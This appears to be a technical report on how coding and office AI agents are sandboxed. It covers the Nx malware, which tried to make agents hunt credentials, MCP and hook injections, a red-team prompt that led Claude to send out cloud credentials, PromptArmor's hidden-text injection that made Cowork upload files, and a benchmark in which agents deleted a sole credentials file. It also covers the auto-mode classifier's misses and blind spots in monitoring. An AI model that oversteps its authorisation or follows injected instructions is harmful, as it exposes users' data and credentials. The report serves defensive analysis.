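GitGuardian reached a similar figure using a different method. Of 366 systems where the script tried to use an agent, 95 ended up with the requested list of files. GitGuardian suggests that many of the other agents refused, and some explicitly did. But many agents failed for more ordinary reasons, so the 271 missing lists can't all be counted as refusals.

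The refusals are mildly encouraging, but they protected very little, because the script still had the tokens it had already taken and could have searched for more files itself. Wiz thinks the attackers used an agent for flexibility and a better chance of avoiding detection, though this added many more ways to fail. Models newer than those of August 2025 would probably search more competently, but it is hard to say whether they would refuse more often.

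### The same installation in a container

Suppose the developer's agent installs the malicious version in the container from the worked example, which has one project folder, one narrow token and two permitted domains. Nobody reports having run this test, so what follows is a prediction based on the script's known behaviour.

The installation succeeds, because the registry is on the list of permitted domains, and the script runs. It finds no SSH keys, cloud logins, wallets or other projects. The shell files it edits belong to the container and disappear with it. It finds no agent to start either, since the harness is on the laptop. (Many people put the whole agent in the container, and then the agent's own login is there for the script to use.)

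The upload also fails, because the script needed GitHub's command-line tool and a login that could create a repository. The domain list does little to stop it, since the script sent its data to GitHub, which a developer has to allow if her code is hosted there. According to Wiz, the attacker deliberately uploaded data only where both the tool and the login were present, probably to avoid having to set up servers. An attacker who expected containers could have got round this by supplying their own GitHub token, like the injection in the worked example.

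The project, including any `.env` file in its folder, is still exposed. If the installation also updates the project's record of package versions, and npm still offers the malicious version, the developer's next install on the laptop could fetch that version again and run it with her full rights.

Any token she passes into the container is also exposed, so the damage depends on how much the token allows. A thief with the token for `fix-test` can push to only one branch. If she had copied in the general token from her GitHub login, the container would have protected the files on her laptop and little else. Google Cloud similarly says that a token limited to particular repositories would have given the attackers far less access in the case it describes.

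A container for the agent also doesn't protect against scripts that the editor runs. Nx Console runs on the laptop, so opening VS Code that evening would have run the script under her account, however carefully she had confined her agent. Google Cloud recommends package managers that block install scripts, or a sandbox around developer tools. Either would have protected against this if the editor's background installations went through it.

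### Package attacks on coding agents in 2026

Attackers continued to target coding agents in 2026, mostly by tampering with or stealing their configuration. The security company Intel 471 reviewed ten months of attacks up to June. It found that attackers were already probing the configuration files of tools such as Cursor and Claude Desktop while registries closed off older routes, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026).

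In February, researchers described a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE. Field Effect's *Typosquatting campaign targets npm, CI pipelines, and AI‑driven development* (2026) counts at least 19 npm packages that imitated popular developer tools. The security company Endor Labs found that the malware added a hostile MCP server to Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue. The server was designed to use prompt injection to make the agent read SSH keys and cloud credentials and pass them on. This theft would happen later, during ordinary work, when the developer expects the agent to read files. The reports describe the malware's design but not how many agents followed the injected instructions.

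In April, attackers took over a release of Bitwarden's command-line password manager for 90 minutes. Khare reports on a personal blog that the malware searched for the configuration files of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. These files can contain logins and MCP server details.

Nx was hit again in May. Hsu writes in *Postmortem* that a contributor installed a malicious package from another project, TanStack, and that within 74 seconds the malware was using the contributor's saved GitHub login. This was possible because, in Hsu's words, "any process running as the user can reach the token". Nx had a setting to refuse package versions less than seven days old, and the malicious version was 77 minutes old. But the version of the package manager Nx used did not support the setting and ignored it without a warning.

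A week later, on 18 May, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console. Kurmi (2026) found in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* that the extension collected Claude Code's configuration along with the usual credentials. GitHub was among the victims. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) reports that the extension compromised an employee's device and the attacker then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

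Removing a compromised package doesn't always remove the attacker's code. Hive Security (2026), an independent blog, describes a wave on 19 May that affected 323 npm packages and planted hooks that Claude Code runs at the start of a session. The hooks were in the project's configuration, so they remained after the developer deleted the package. The container in the worked example is exposed to this problem because it shares the project folder with the laptop and the harness runs outside it. A script confined to the container could write a hook into that folder, and the harness could then run it on the laptop with all the developer's rights.

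## Claude Code: from permission prompts to an operating-system sandbox

The Nx attack did so much damage because a developer's account has access to so much, and Claude Code deliberately runs its agent under that account so the agent can use the developer's existing setup. To fix a failing test, for example, an agent may need a particular compiler, a running database and a login to a private package registry. These already work on the developer's machine, but somebody would have to set them up again in a container. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that a coding agent without access to the user's files, shell and network would be of limited use.

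Anthropic also argues that developers can judge the agent's proposed actions because they can read shell commands, know that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it, and already run `npm install` on strangers' packages several times a week. The last point is weak reassurance, since the Nx malware reached its victims through `npm install`.

Git provides a further safeguard by keeping earlier versions of a project, so a developer can undo a bad edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for letting the agent edit project files without a safety review. But git can't restore files it never stored, such as the `.env` files that developers usually leave out because they hold secrets, and it can't take back data that has left the machine.

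### Asking before each action

At launch, Claude Code could read files and run a few harmless commands, such as `echo`, without asking. It needed permission to write a file, run any other shell command or use the network. In the worked example, the developer would have to approve the edit, the test run and the push.

By Anthropic's count, users approved about 93 per cent of these prompts, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove much on its own, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which is more telling because it suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

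Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on a coding task, and replaced one of their permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't using their own machines, so they had little to lose by approving the command, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an alternative to prompts. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes don't explain the decline.

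An independent study found more mixed results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly said yes when asked.

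So asking less often did not make people more careful. In Yan's figures, approving each action also did slightly better than automatic review, although the gap of under six points is small compared with the study's margins of error. Prompts may work better for people who see 18 of them than for developers who see hundreds.

Many developers have stopped answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

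### Limits beneath the harness

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, added in October 2025, for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which starts a process with a restricted view of the machine. Neither needs a container image, so the agent can use the compilers and packages already installed on the machine without getting all of the developer's access.

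Claude Code runs the agent's test command inside the sandbox, a per-process check like Codex CLI's. By default, the command and any processes it starts can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added.

Sandboxed commands have no direct route to the network. On Linux they run in a separate network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to a proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. The first time a command needs the package registry, Claude Code normally asks the developer, who can allow that domain for the session or permanently.

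File limits and network limits depend on each other. If a command could contact any server, it could read the developer's SSH keys and upload them. If it could write to any file, it could change a shell startup file or Claude Code's own settings, and a later process that loaded the file would run outside the sandbox with full network access.

With these limits in place, Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking about each one. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Some of the missing prompts would have been useful. With automatic approval on, a sandboxed command can delete almost any file in the project without a prompt, even in the mode where Claude Code asks before editing the same file with its file tools.

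### What stays inherited with the sandbox on

The sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation, and runs on Windows only inside a Linux subsystem. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the developer has configured it to stop. Even when the sandbox is working, commands still inherit a good deal of access.

| Access | Default with the sandbox on | How to narrow it |
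|---|---|---|
| Files that shell commands can read | Nearly the whole computer, credential files included | Block reads outside the working folders, or list files to protect |
| Environment variables | Passed on to commands, tokens included | List the variables to remove |
| Network access for shell commands | Domains the developer has allowed, with a prompt for new ones | Refuse unlisted domains without asking |
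| Built-in file and web tools | Outside the sandbox, under Claude Code's permission rules | Run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine |
| Hooks and local MCP servers | Outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access | Run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine |
| Commands that fail in the sandbox | The agent may retry them outside it, usually after approval | Turn the retry off |

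The default read access conflicts with Anthropic's claim at launch that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a developer's SSH keys. Under the current defaults, a sandboxed command can read those keys, and only the network limit stops it from sending them out. Anthropic warns that data can still get out if a broad domain such as `github.com` is allowed, as it did in the Nx attack. By default, the proxy also relies on the host name a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its destination.

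Newer versions let the developer decide about some of these reads. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, the first time the agent's file tools read outside the working folders in this mode, Claude Code asks the developer whether to keep allowing such reads. If she blocks them, sandboxed commands can't read most of her own files either. If she allows them, Claude Code doesn't ask again.

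The sandbox doesn't confine hooks or local MCP servers, which is a larger gap because attackers have already used both against coding agents. It does make them harder to plant, since sandboxed commands cannot write to Claude Code's settings, its hooks or the file that lists a project's MCP servers, even inside the project folder. This would have stopped the script in the earlier container example from leaving a hook for the harness to run on the laptop.

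Some everyday tools don't work in the sandbox. Docker is incompatible with it, and on macOS `git push` fails if the project uses SSH. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, may also fail on macOS. Anthropic often suggests excluding such tools from the sandbox, which lets them run with the developer's full access. Excluding `gh` restores the agent's access to the saved login that the Nx script used. The exception applies only when `gh` appears in the command the agent sends, so an install script that called it internally would stay confined. But if the developer excludes a script in her project, the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

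Older permission rules can also weaken the sandbox. If the developer once allowed every `curl` command, which transfers data over the network, to see fewer prompts, that rule also lets Claude Code retry `curl` outside the sandbox without asking her, which she probably didn't intend.

The sandbox hardly improves reproducibility, because a colleague who copies its settings will still run commands with whatever programs are on their own machine. The settings do record which folders and domains the developer has permanently allowed, information that someone investigating an incident could not get from an ordinary login.

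### A pasted prompt and an untrusted folder

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled exercise to test what happens when an attacker reaches the agent through its user. A researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt looked like routine work instructions, but one step was to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

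Anthropic chose this one prompt because it worked, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. It does show why training a model to ignore instructions in web pages and files isn't enough. Like the instruction the Nx script gave to its victims' agents, this one came from the user, whom an agent is supposed to obey. Anthropic concludes that the only defences that work here are file limits that keep the credentials out of reach and network limits that block the upload regardless of anyone's intent.

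The sandbox's default settings would provide only part of that. A sandboxed command could still read the credentials. The upload would need access to a new domain, so in the original prompting mode Claude Code would ask the employee, who had already been persuaded that the task was routine. In bypass mode it would not ask. To block the upload reliably, the employee or the company would have to configure Claude Code to refuse unlisted domains without asking, and turn off the retry outside the sandbox.

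Attackers can exploit permission settings themselves. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder when she first opens it there, but it read the project's settings before asking. If those settings defined a hook, the hook would run. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code before she saw the question. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's settings.

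The fix does not settle how much control a project's settings have once the developer has trusted the folder. According to the current documentation, they cannot turn off the sandbox's file limits or start a session in bypass mode. But they can still exclude commands from the sandbox, unless the developer or an administrator has locked those settings. Until version 2.1.285, they could also turn the retry outside the sandbox back on after the developer had turned it off in her own settings. Most people probably take trusting a folder to mean being willing to work on the code in it, which is much less than letting the project change how the sandbox works.

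### Out-of-scope actions in harmless tasks

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data without the user's authorisation. Their benchmark, Overeager-Bench, contains 500 harmless tasks. They ran it about 7,500 times on four products (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent) with six models.

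In one task, the agent has to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production credentials. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted everything. It had completed the task as worded, so the run would have passed an ordinary test of coding ability.

The researchers logged the agents' shell commands and internal tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run. Fixed rules then checked for specific violations, such as the deletion of `.env.old`. To make sure that each candidate task could be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones, the researchers ran scripted agents of both kinds through it. This check eliminated none of the 505 candidates. The researchers rejected only five, all as duplicates.

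The table gives the share of runs with at least one violation, for the three models that the researchers ran in all four products.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues turned off the products' approval checks and used tasks chosen to tempt the agent. The 27.7 per cent rate is therefore closer to what a developer in bypass mode might see on such tasks than to the rate for a developer who reads and answers prompts. The figure also covers only one pairing of product and model. With the other two models, Claude Code did about as well as Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more often than GLM-4.6 but committed fewer of the most serious violations, 14 against 39.

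Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low violation rates to its habit of stopping to ask before it continues, although those rates exclude runs that timed out. This caution did not obviously reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed about 75 per cent of tasks and Claude Code about 70 per cent.

Two people rechecked 50 of the verdicts. They upheld 19 of the 25 violations that the rules had found and found no others. But they could see the rules' verdicts as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

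The researchers also tested whether stating the limits in the prompt helps, using two versions of 76 tasks that differed only in a passage setting out what the user had agreed to. Without the passage, the violation rate rose from 0 to 17.1 per cent for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much weaker in the main benchmark, where GLM-4.6's rate differed by only 2.6 percentage points between tasks with no stated limits and tasks with explicit ones. A clear prompt is worth writing, but these results don't justify relying on it as a boundary.

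Neither the sandbox nor version control would have saved `.env.old`. The file was inside the folder where the agent was supposed to work, so the sandbox would have allowed the deletion, and a file of secrets is unlikely to be in git. Preventing this sort of mistake requires checking the action against what the user asked for.

### A second model in place of the prompt

*Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as Anthropic's middle path between constant approvals and skipping permission checks. The mode uses a reviewing model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

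In the original design, Claude Code allowed reads and edits inside the project without a check. The classifier reviewed all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It made a quick decision first and reasoned at length only about actions it had flagged.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's arguments from influencing the check and hostile text in a web page or file from reaching the classifier directly. However, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

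Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions, and all the results are self-reported.

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

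In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but the classifier might treat the request as permission to do so. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

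Even with a 17 per cent miss rate, the classifier is a clear improvement for a developer in bypass mode. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. A difference that large would probably persist in a more realistic setting, though its size might change.

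The classifier's reliance on the user's messages is also a weakness. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode from outside Anthropic by prompting the agent to make particular calls and recording the verdicts. When the instruction was in the user's message instead of the system prompt, auto mode allowed every call. If a user pastes in an attacker's prompt, the classifier treats its requests as the user's own.

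Anthropic has since described "hard denies", actions such as sending secrets to an outside service that the classifier should block even when the user asks for them. If they work as intended, file and network limits are no longer the only defence against a pasted prompt like the one in the February exercise. But hard denies work only if the classifier identifies the action correctly, while a network limit blocks the connection regardless of how the action is classified.

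Outsiders can also check the sandbox more closely than auto mode. Anthropic has published the sandbox's source code, so anyone can examine how it enforces its limits. It has not released auto mode's source code, and *Ajar* could measure auto mode only by running it inside Claude Code.

Even when both systems are on, sometimes only one checks a command. The sandbox can automatically approve the commands it confines, and in sessions without Anthropic's newer server-side review, those commands apparently skip the classifier. Deleting `.env.old` could then go unchecked, even though the classifier's default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

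In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, and current versions start most interactive sessions in it. Developers still have to turn on the sandbox. It is odd to make auto mode the default before the sandbox, since Anthropic's own engineers describe auto mode's classifier as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

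## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine with chosen folders and domains

A permission prompt only helps someone who can judge the action it describes. Claude Code's users can usually understand shell commands, though many stop reading them after dozens of prompts. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026, is an agent for general office work, and most of its users probably don't program.

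Anthropic gives the example of the command `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. An office worker has no reason to know this, or to notice that a slightly different pattern would also delete her reports. Anthropic concluded that when approving an exception takes expertise most users lack, the boundary should be absolute and always on, so it put Cowork in a virtual machine.

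### What enters the machine

The first version of Cowork used the operating system's own hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them separate from the host. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, file system and processes. The only parts of the host visible inside it were a folder the user had selected and the `.claude` folder, which holds settings for Claude.

If a property manager wants Cowork to compare loan estimates, she selects the folder that holds them, and the agent can't see the rest of her documents. She doesn't need to know shell commands to do this. Her choice comes close to what Miller and colleagues mean by a capability, because selecting the folder both names it and grants access to it.

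Cowork can mount a folder in three modes. In read-only mode, the agent can read the files but not change them. In read-write mode, it can also create, edit and delete them. The third mode, read-write-no-delete, allows everything except deletion. This mode would have prevented the mistake in Qu and colleagues' test, where an agent tidying a folder deleted the only copy of a set of credentials. It protects less against bad edits, since an agent that can rewrite a file can presumably also empty it. Anthropic also makes Cowork ask the user before permanently deleting any file. Office workers can judge that request better than they can judge a shell command, because they know whether they still need the file.

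Companies can restrict their staff to a list of allowed folders. Anthropic advises administrators not to put the home folder on the list, because it holds SSH keys and shell startup files, which Claude can read even in read-only mode. According to Anthropic's *Configuration reference*, users can attach any folder if the administrator sets no list.

Folder limits can fail if the software checks the wrong path. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder. If Cowork checked only the link's own location, a link inside the permitted folder could give the agent access to the rest of the disk. Cowork therefore has to check where the link leads. Hard links are harder to guard against, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and there is nothing to follow. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which describes a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, warns that an agent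 can read and change an outside file if the shared folder contains a hard link to it.

The user's saved logins stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords, and never enter the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets its own session token, which has narrower rights than the user's login and which Anthropic can revoke without affecting that login. The token also gives the agent its own identity, which the agent on the developer's laptop lacked.

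An egress allowlist limits the agent's network access. In the configuration Anthropic documents for companies using Claude through another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, the list covers web fetches, shell commands and package installations. If the administrator leaves it empty, these can reach only the service that runs the model. The list does not cover web searches, which run at the provider, or traffic to MCP servers. A company that permits no outside domains but connects an MCP server for email still gives the agent a way to send data out.

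A virtual machine is a stronger boundary than a container against code that tries to break out. Processes in an ordinary container make their requests directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can give an attacker control of the whole host. In a virtual machine, those requests go to the guest's own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Docker trusts this boundary enough to give agents administrator rights inside its microVMs. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, two of which are outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control inside. A virtual machine starts more slowly than a container because a whole machine has to boot. It also doesn't limit the access people deliberately grant, so an agent can damage a writable folder or misuse a permitted domain just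 as easily from a virtual machine as from a container.

### What moved back to the host

At first, Cowork ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. Claude Code, by contrast, has a process outside the sandbox that determines whether to enforce the limits on each command, and a persuasive injection or a careless click can cause it to exempt a command. Cowork had no such process, so an attacker could not get a command exempted this way.

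Under this design, if the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude could not even help the user find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and kept only code execution in the machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that if the machine is down, the file and web tools keep working while shell commands return "workspace unavailable". This is safer than Claude Code's default, which is to run commands unsandboxed when its sandbox is unavailable.

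Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updating it could break the software they depended on. Some could not run there at all because they had to communicate with other programs on the user's computer, such as a database.

In October 2026, Anthropic began running new sessions on its own servers by default, according to its *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The local virtual machine remains for existing desktop deployments and for companies that get Claude through another provider. Some of these companies are not allowed to send data through Anthropic's own products.

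| | First version | Later desktop version | Cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In the same temporary sandbox |
| Access to the user's files | Through the mounted folder | File tools on the user's computer; shell commands through the mounted folder | Through the desktop app, for connected folders |
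| Local MCP servers | In the virtual machine, where possible | On the user's computer | Do not run in the cloud |

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop to the host had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to any code the agent runs. This argument works well for shell commands, but the tools that read and write files and fetch web pages now also run on the host, where only a permission system in the app restricts them to the selected folders and permitted domains. A serious bug in that system could expose anything the user's account can reach, whereas in the first version the virtual machine would have contained it.

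The arrangement resembles the per-tool checks that Li and colleagues found in Gemini CLI, except that Cowork's shell has a strong boundary of its own. The file tools and the shell sometimes have access to different folders. On Windows, for example, if a user attaches a folder on a USB stick, the file tools can open it but shell commands cannot, because the virtual machine does not mount removable drives.

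Local MCP servers have regained more access than the file tools because they run on the host, where they can again access everything the user can. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Docker also chose to run local MCP servers on the host, outside its microVMs.

Plugins, which add skills, hooks and MCP servers to Claude, can also give it access to the host. In the version for other providers, Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* says the app asks users to confirm before they install a plugin their company didn't supply, because the plugin may run code on the device. On Windows, at least, hooks in Cowork sessions run on the device, not in the virtual machine. So the property manager may again face a question she can't judge, which Anthropic built the virtual machine to avoid. An administrator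 can prevent this by blocking user-added plugins and local MCP servers.

Computer use, another Cowork feature, operates outside the virtual machine. It lets Claude click and type in the user's own applications, and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude asks before using each application, and Anthropic blocks some by default, such as those for trading investments. But an application the user has approved can open one the user hasn't. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome without the user having given Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. Anthropic does not offer computer use in Cowork on its Team and Enterprise plans.

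Cloud sessions remove much of the inherited access. By default, the sandbox cannot reach the company's private network, and its tokens expire within hours. The agent can open local files only in folders the user has connected, and only through the desktop app while it is online. But Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens, so cloud sessions may not suit a company that chose the desktop version to keep documents on its own computers.

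### Files sent through an approved domain

Two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that an injection could make it send files out through a permitted domain, as in the worked example. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property files, much like the property manager's. She then uploads a Word document she found online, which is presented as a skill, a file of instructions for a type of task. The document contains an injection in one-point white text on a white background, so she has almost no chance of seeing it.

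The injection contained instructions for Claude to send the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file-upload service. It also included the attacker's API key, a secret string that identifies an account to a service. When she asked Cowork to analyse her files with the skill, Claude ran a `curl` command in the virtual machine that uploaded the loan estimate, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

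Cowork cannot work without `api.anthropic.com`, so that address was on the allowlist, and the proxy that checked outgoing traffic let the connection through. The proxy's rule covered where the data was going but not whose account would receive it, so the file got out even though the virtual machine worked as Anthropic had designed it.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a second test, it got Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better, to send out customer records by the same route. The two tests show that the route was open to more than one model, but not how often such attacks would work.

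Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a short note on PromptArmor's report, called the attack a "creative workaround". According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic's later account describes a case that closely matches PromptArmor's, without naming who reported it. It lists the case as a risk the company had missed, although Anthropic already knew about the flaw if PromptArmor's history is right.

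At release, Anthropic warned users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it is unfair to ask this of people who don't program. The objection seems right, especially since Anthropic chose a virtual machine because it did not expect these users to assess commands.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the Anthropic API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the machine's session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material themselves. Anthropic put the check in the machine because the attacker's key is valid for the attacker's own requests, and its servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program.

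Anthropic now considers each allowlist entry a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function that anyone can reach through it. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Permitting `api.anthropic.com` so that Cowork could run the model also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account. The entry was still not a capability in Miller and colleagues' sense, because it didn't specify an account. Requiring the session token brings it closer, since each request must now include a specific permission for a specific account.

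The fix covers only Anthropic's own API. Many other services let people download and upload at the same address. The npm registry, for example, accepts new packages at the address where it serves existing ones, so an administrator who allows it for installing packages may also have allowed publishing with an attacker's token. To close each route, someone has to find out what the service can do and have a proxy decrypt the traffic to see which account a request uses. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation reached the internet through a service that their sandbox could contact.

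Anthropic also notes that the established components, including the hypervisor, held up well, and that the part that failed was an allowlist proxy it had written itself. It also wrote the permission system that now limits Cowork's file tools on the host, so the proxy's failure is a reason for some caution about the company's claim that moving the agent loop reduced security only slightly.

### Activity that monitoring software cannot see

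Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR could not monitor what Claude was doing. The boundary that stops programs inside the virtual machine from reaching the host also stops programs on the host from monitoring them, so EDR detects only a single hypervisor process. In PromptArmor's demonstration, it could not have detected `curl` starting or opening the loan estimate. EDR can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the company's computers.

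As a partial substitute, Cowork can export records of its activity to a server the customer chooses, using OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data. Anthropic's article on containment says that administrators retrieve these records after the fact rather than monitoring activity live. Anthropic's newer *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream, so the delay has presumably shrunk. But Cowork records a tool's result only after the tool has finished, and by then an upload is complete. It also exports nothing until an administrator has set up a server to receive the records.

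By default, current versions of Cowork export only metadata, such as the user's email address, the paths of connected folders, the name of each tool and whether it succeeded. For the attack on the property files, this would show that Claude had run a shell command successfully, but not the command, the file or the attacker's key. An administrator can choose to record commands and file paths as well. The company's log would then include the `curl` command, but also any password that appeared in a command. For sessions that users start on the web or a phone, Cowork exports only metadata, whatever the administrator chooses.

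Even the fuller log records the agent's tool calls rather than operating system activity. The event types Anthropic documents cover prompts, responses, model requests, permission decisions and tool results, but not the processes that a command starts. If Claude installed a package with a malicious install script, like the one in the Nx attack, the log might show only a successful `npm install`. EDR on an ordinary laptop could at least record the script's processes.

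These records also come from the harness, so an auditor needs a second source to check them against, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. For a time, Cowork gave administrators few other records. According to Anthropic's earlier architecture page, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use of Claude. The Compliance API now covers Cowork.

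Anthropic made the opposite trade-off with local MCP servers. Moving them out of the virtual machine gave them back the user's full access, but it also let company monitoring software watch them again like any other program on the computer.

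## Credentials kept outside the sandbox

The virtual machine around Claude Cowork stops programs inside it from opening other files on the user's computer, but it does not protect files stored in a cloud service. The kernel and hypervisor control access only to the local machine, while a remote service such as GitHub accepts or rejects each request mainly based on the credential sent with it.

Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. If the developer's container holds a token that can delete repositories, an agent that follows a hostile instruction can delete them all without touching any file outside the container. If the token leaks, whoever obtains it can do the same from another computer.

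In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of KloudStax describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. He doesn't name the engineer's employer or say how it had isolated the agents, so outsiders can't check the story. But no limit on local files or processes would have capped that bill.

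A sandbox can protect remote services only by blocking the connection or keeping the credential away from the agent. Blocking the connection rules out a lot of useful work, such as pushing a branch to a code host, so the remaining option is to keep the credential outside the sandbox.

### Four ways to give an agent a login

The developer can let the agent inherit the login she already uses, or pass a token into the container as an environment variable. She can also issue a token that covers one task and soon expires, or keep the token outside the container and have a credential proxy add it to the agent's requests.

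| Arrangement | What the agent's processes hold | What a thief can do with a copy | What a hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited login | Her own saved login | Most of what she can do at the service, until she revokes it | The same |
| Token passed as a variable | The token | Whatever the token allows, until it expires or she revokes it | The same |
| Short-lived scoped token | A token for one task | That task's actions, for minutes or hours | The same |
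| Credential proxy | A placeholder, or a credential that only the proxy accepts | Little, since the service itself won't accept it | Whatever the proxy lets through |

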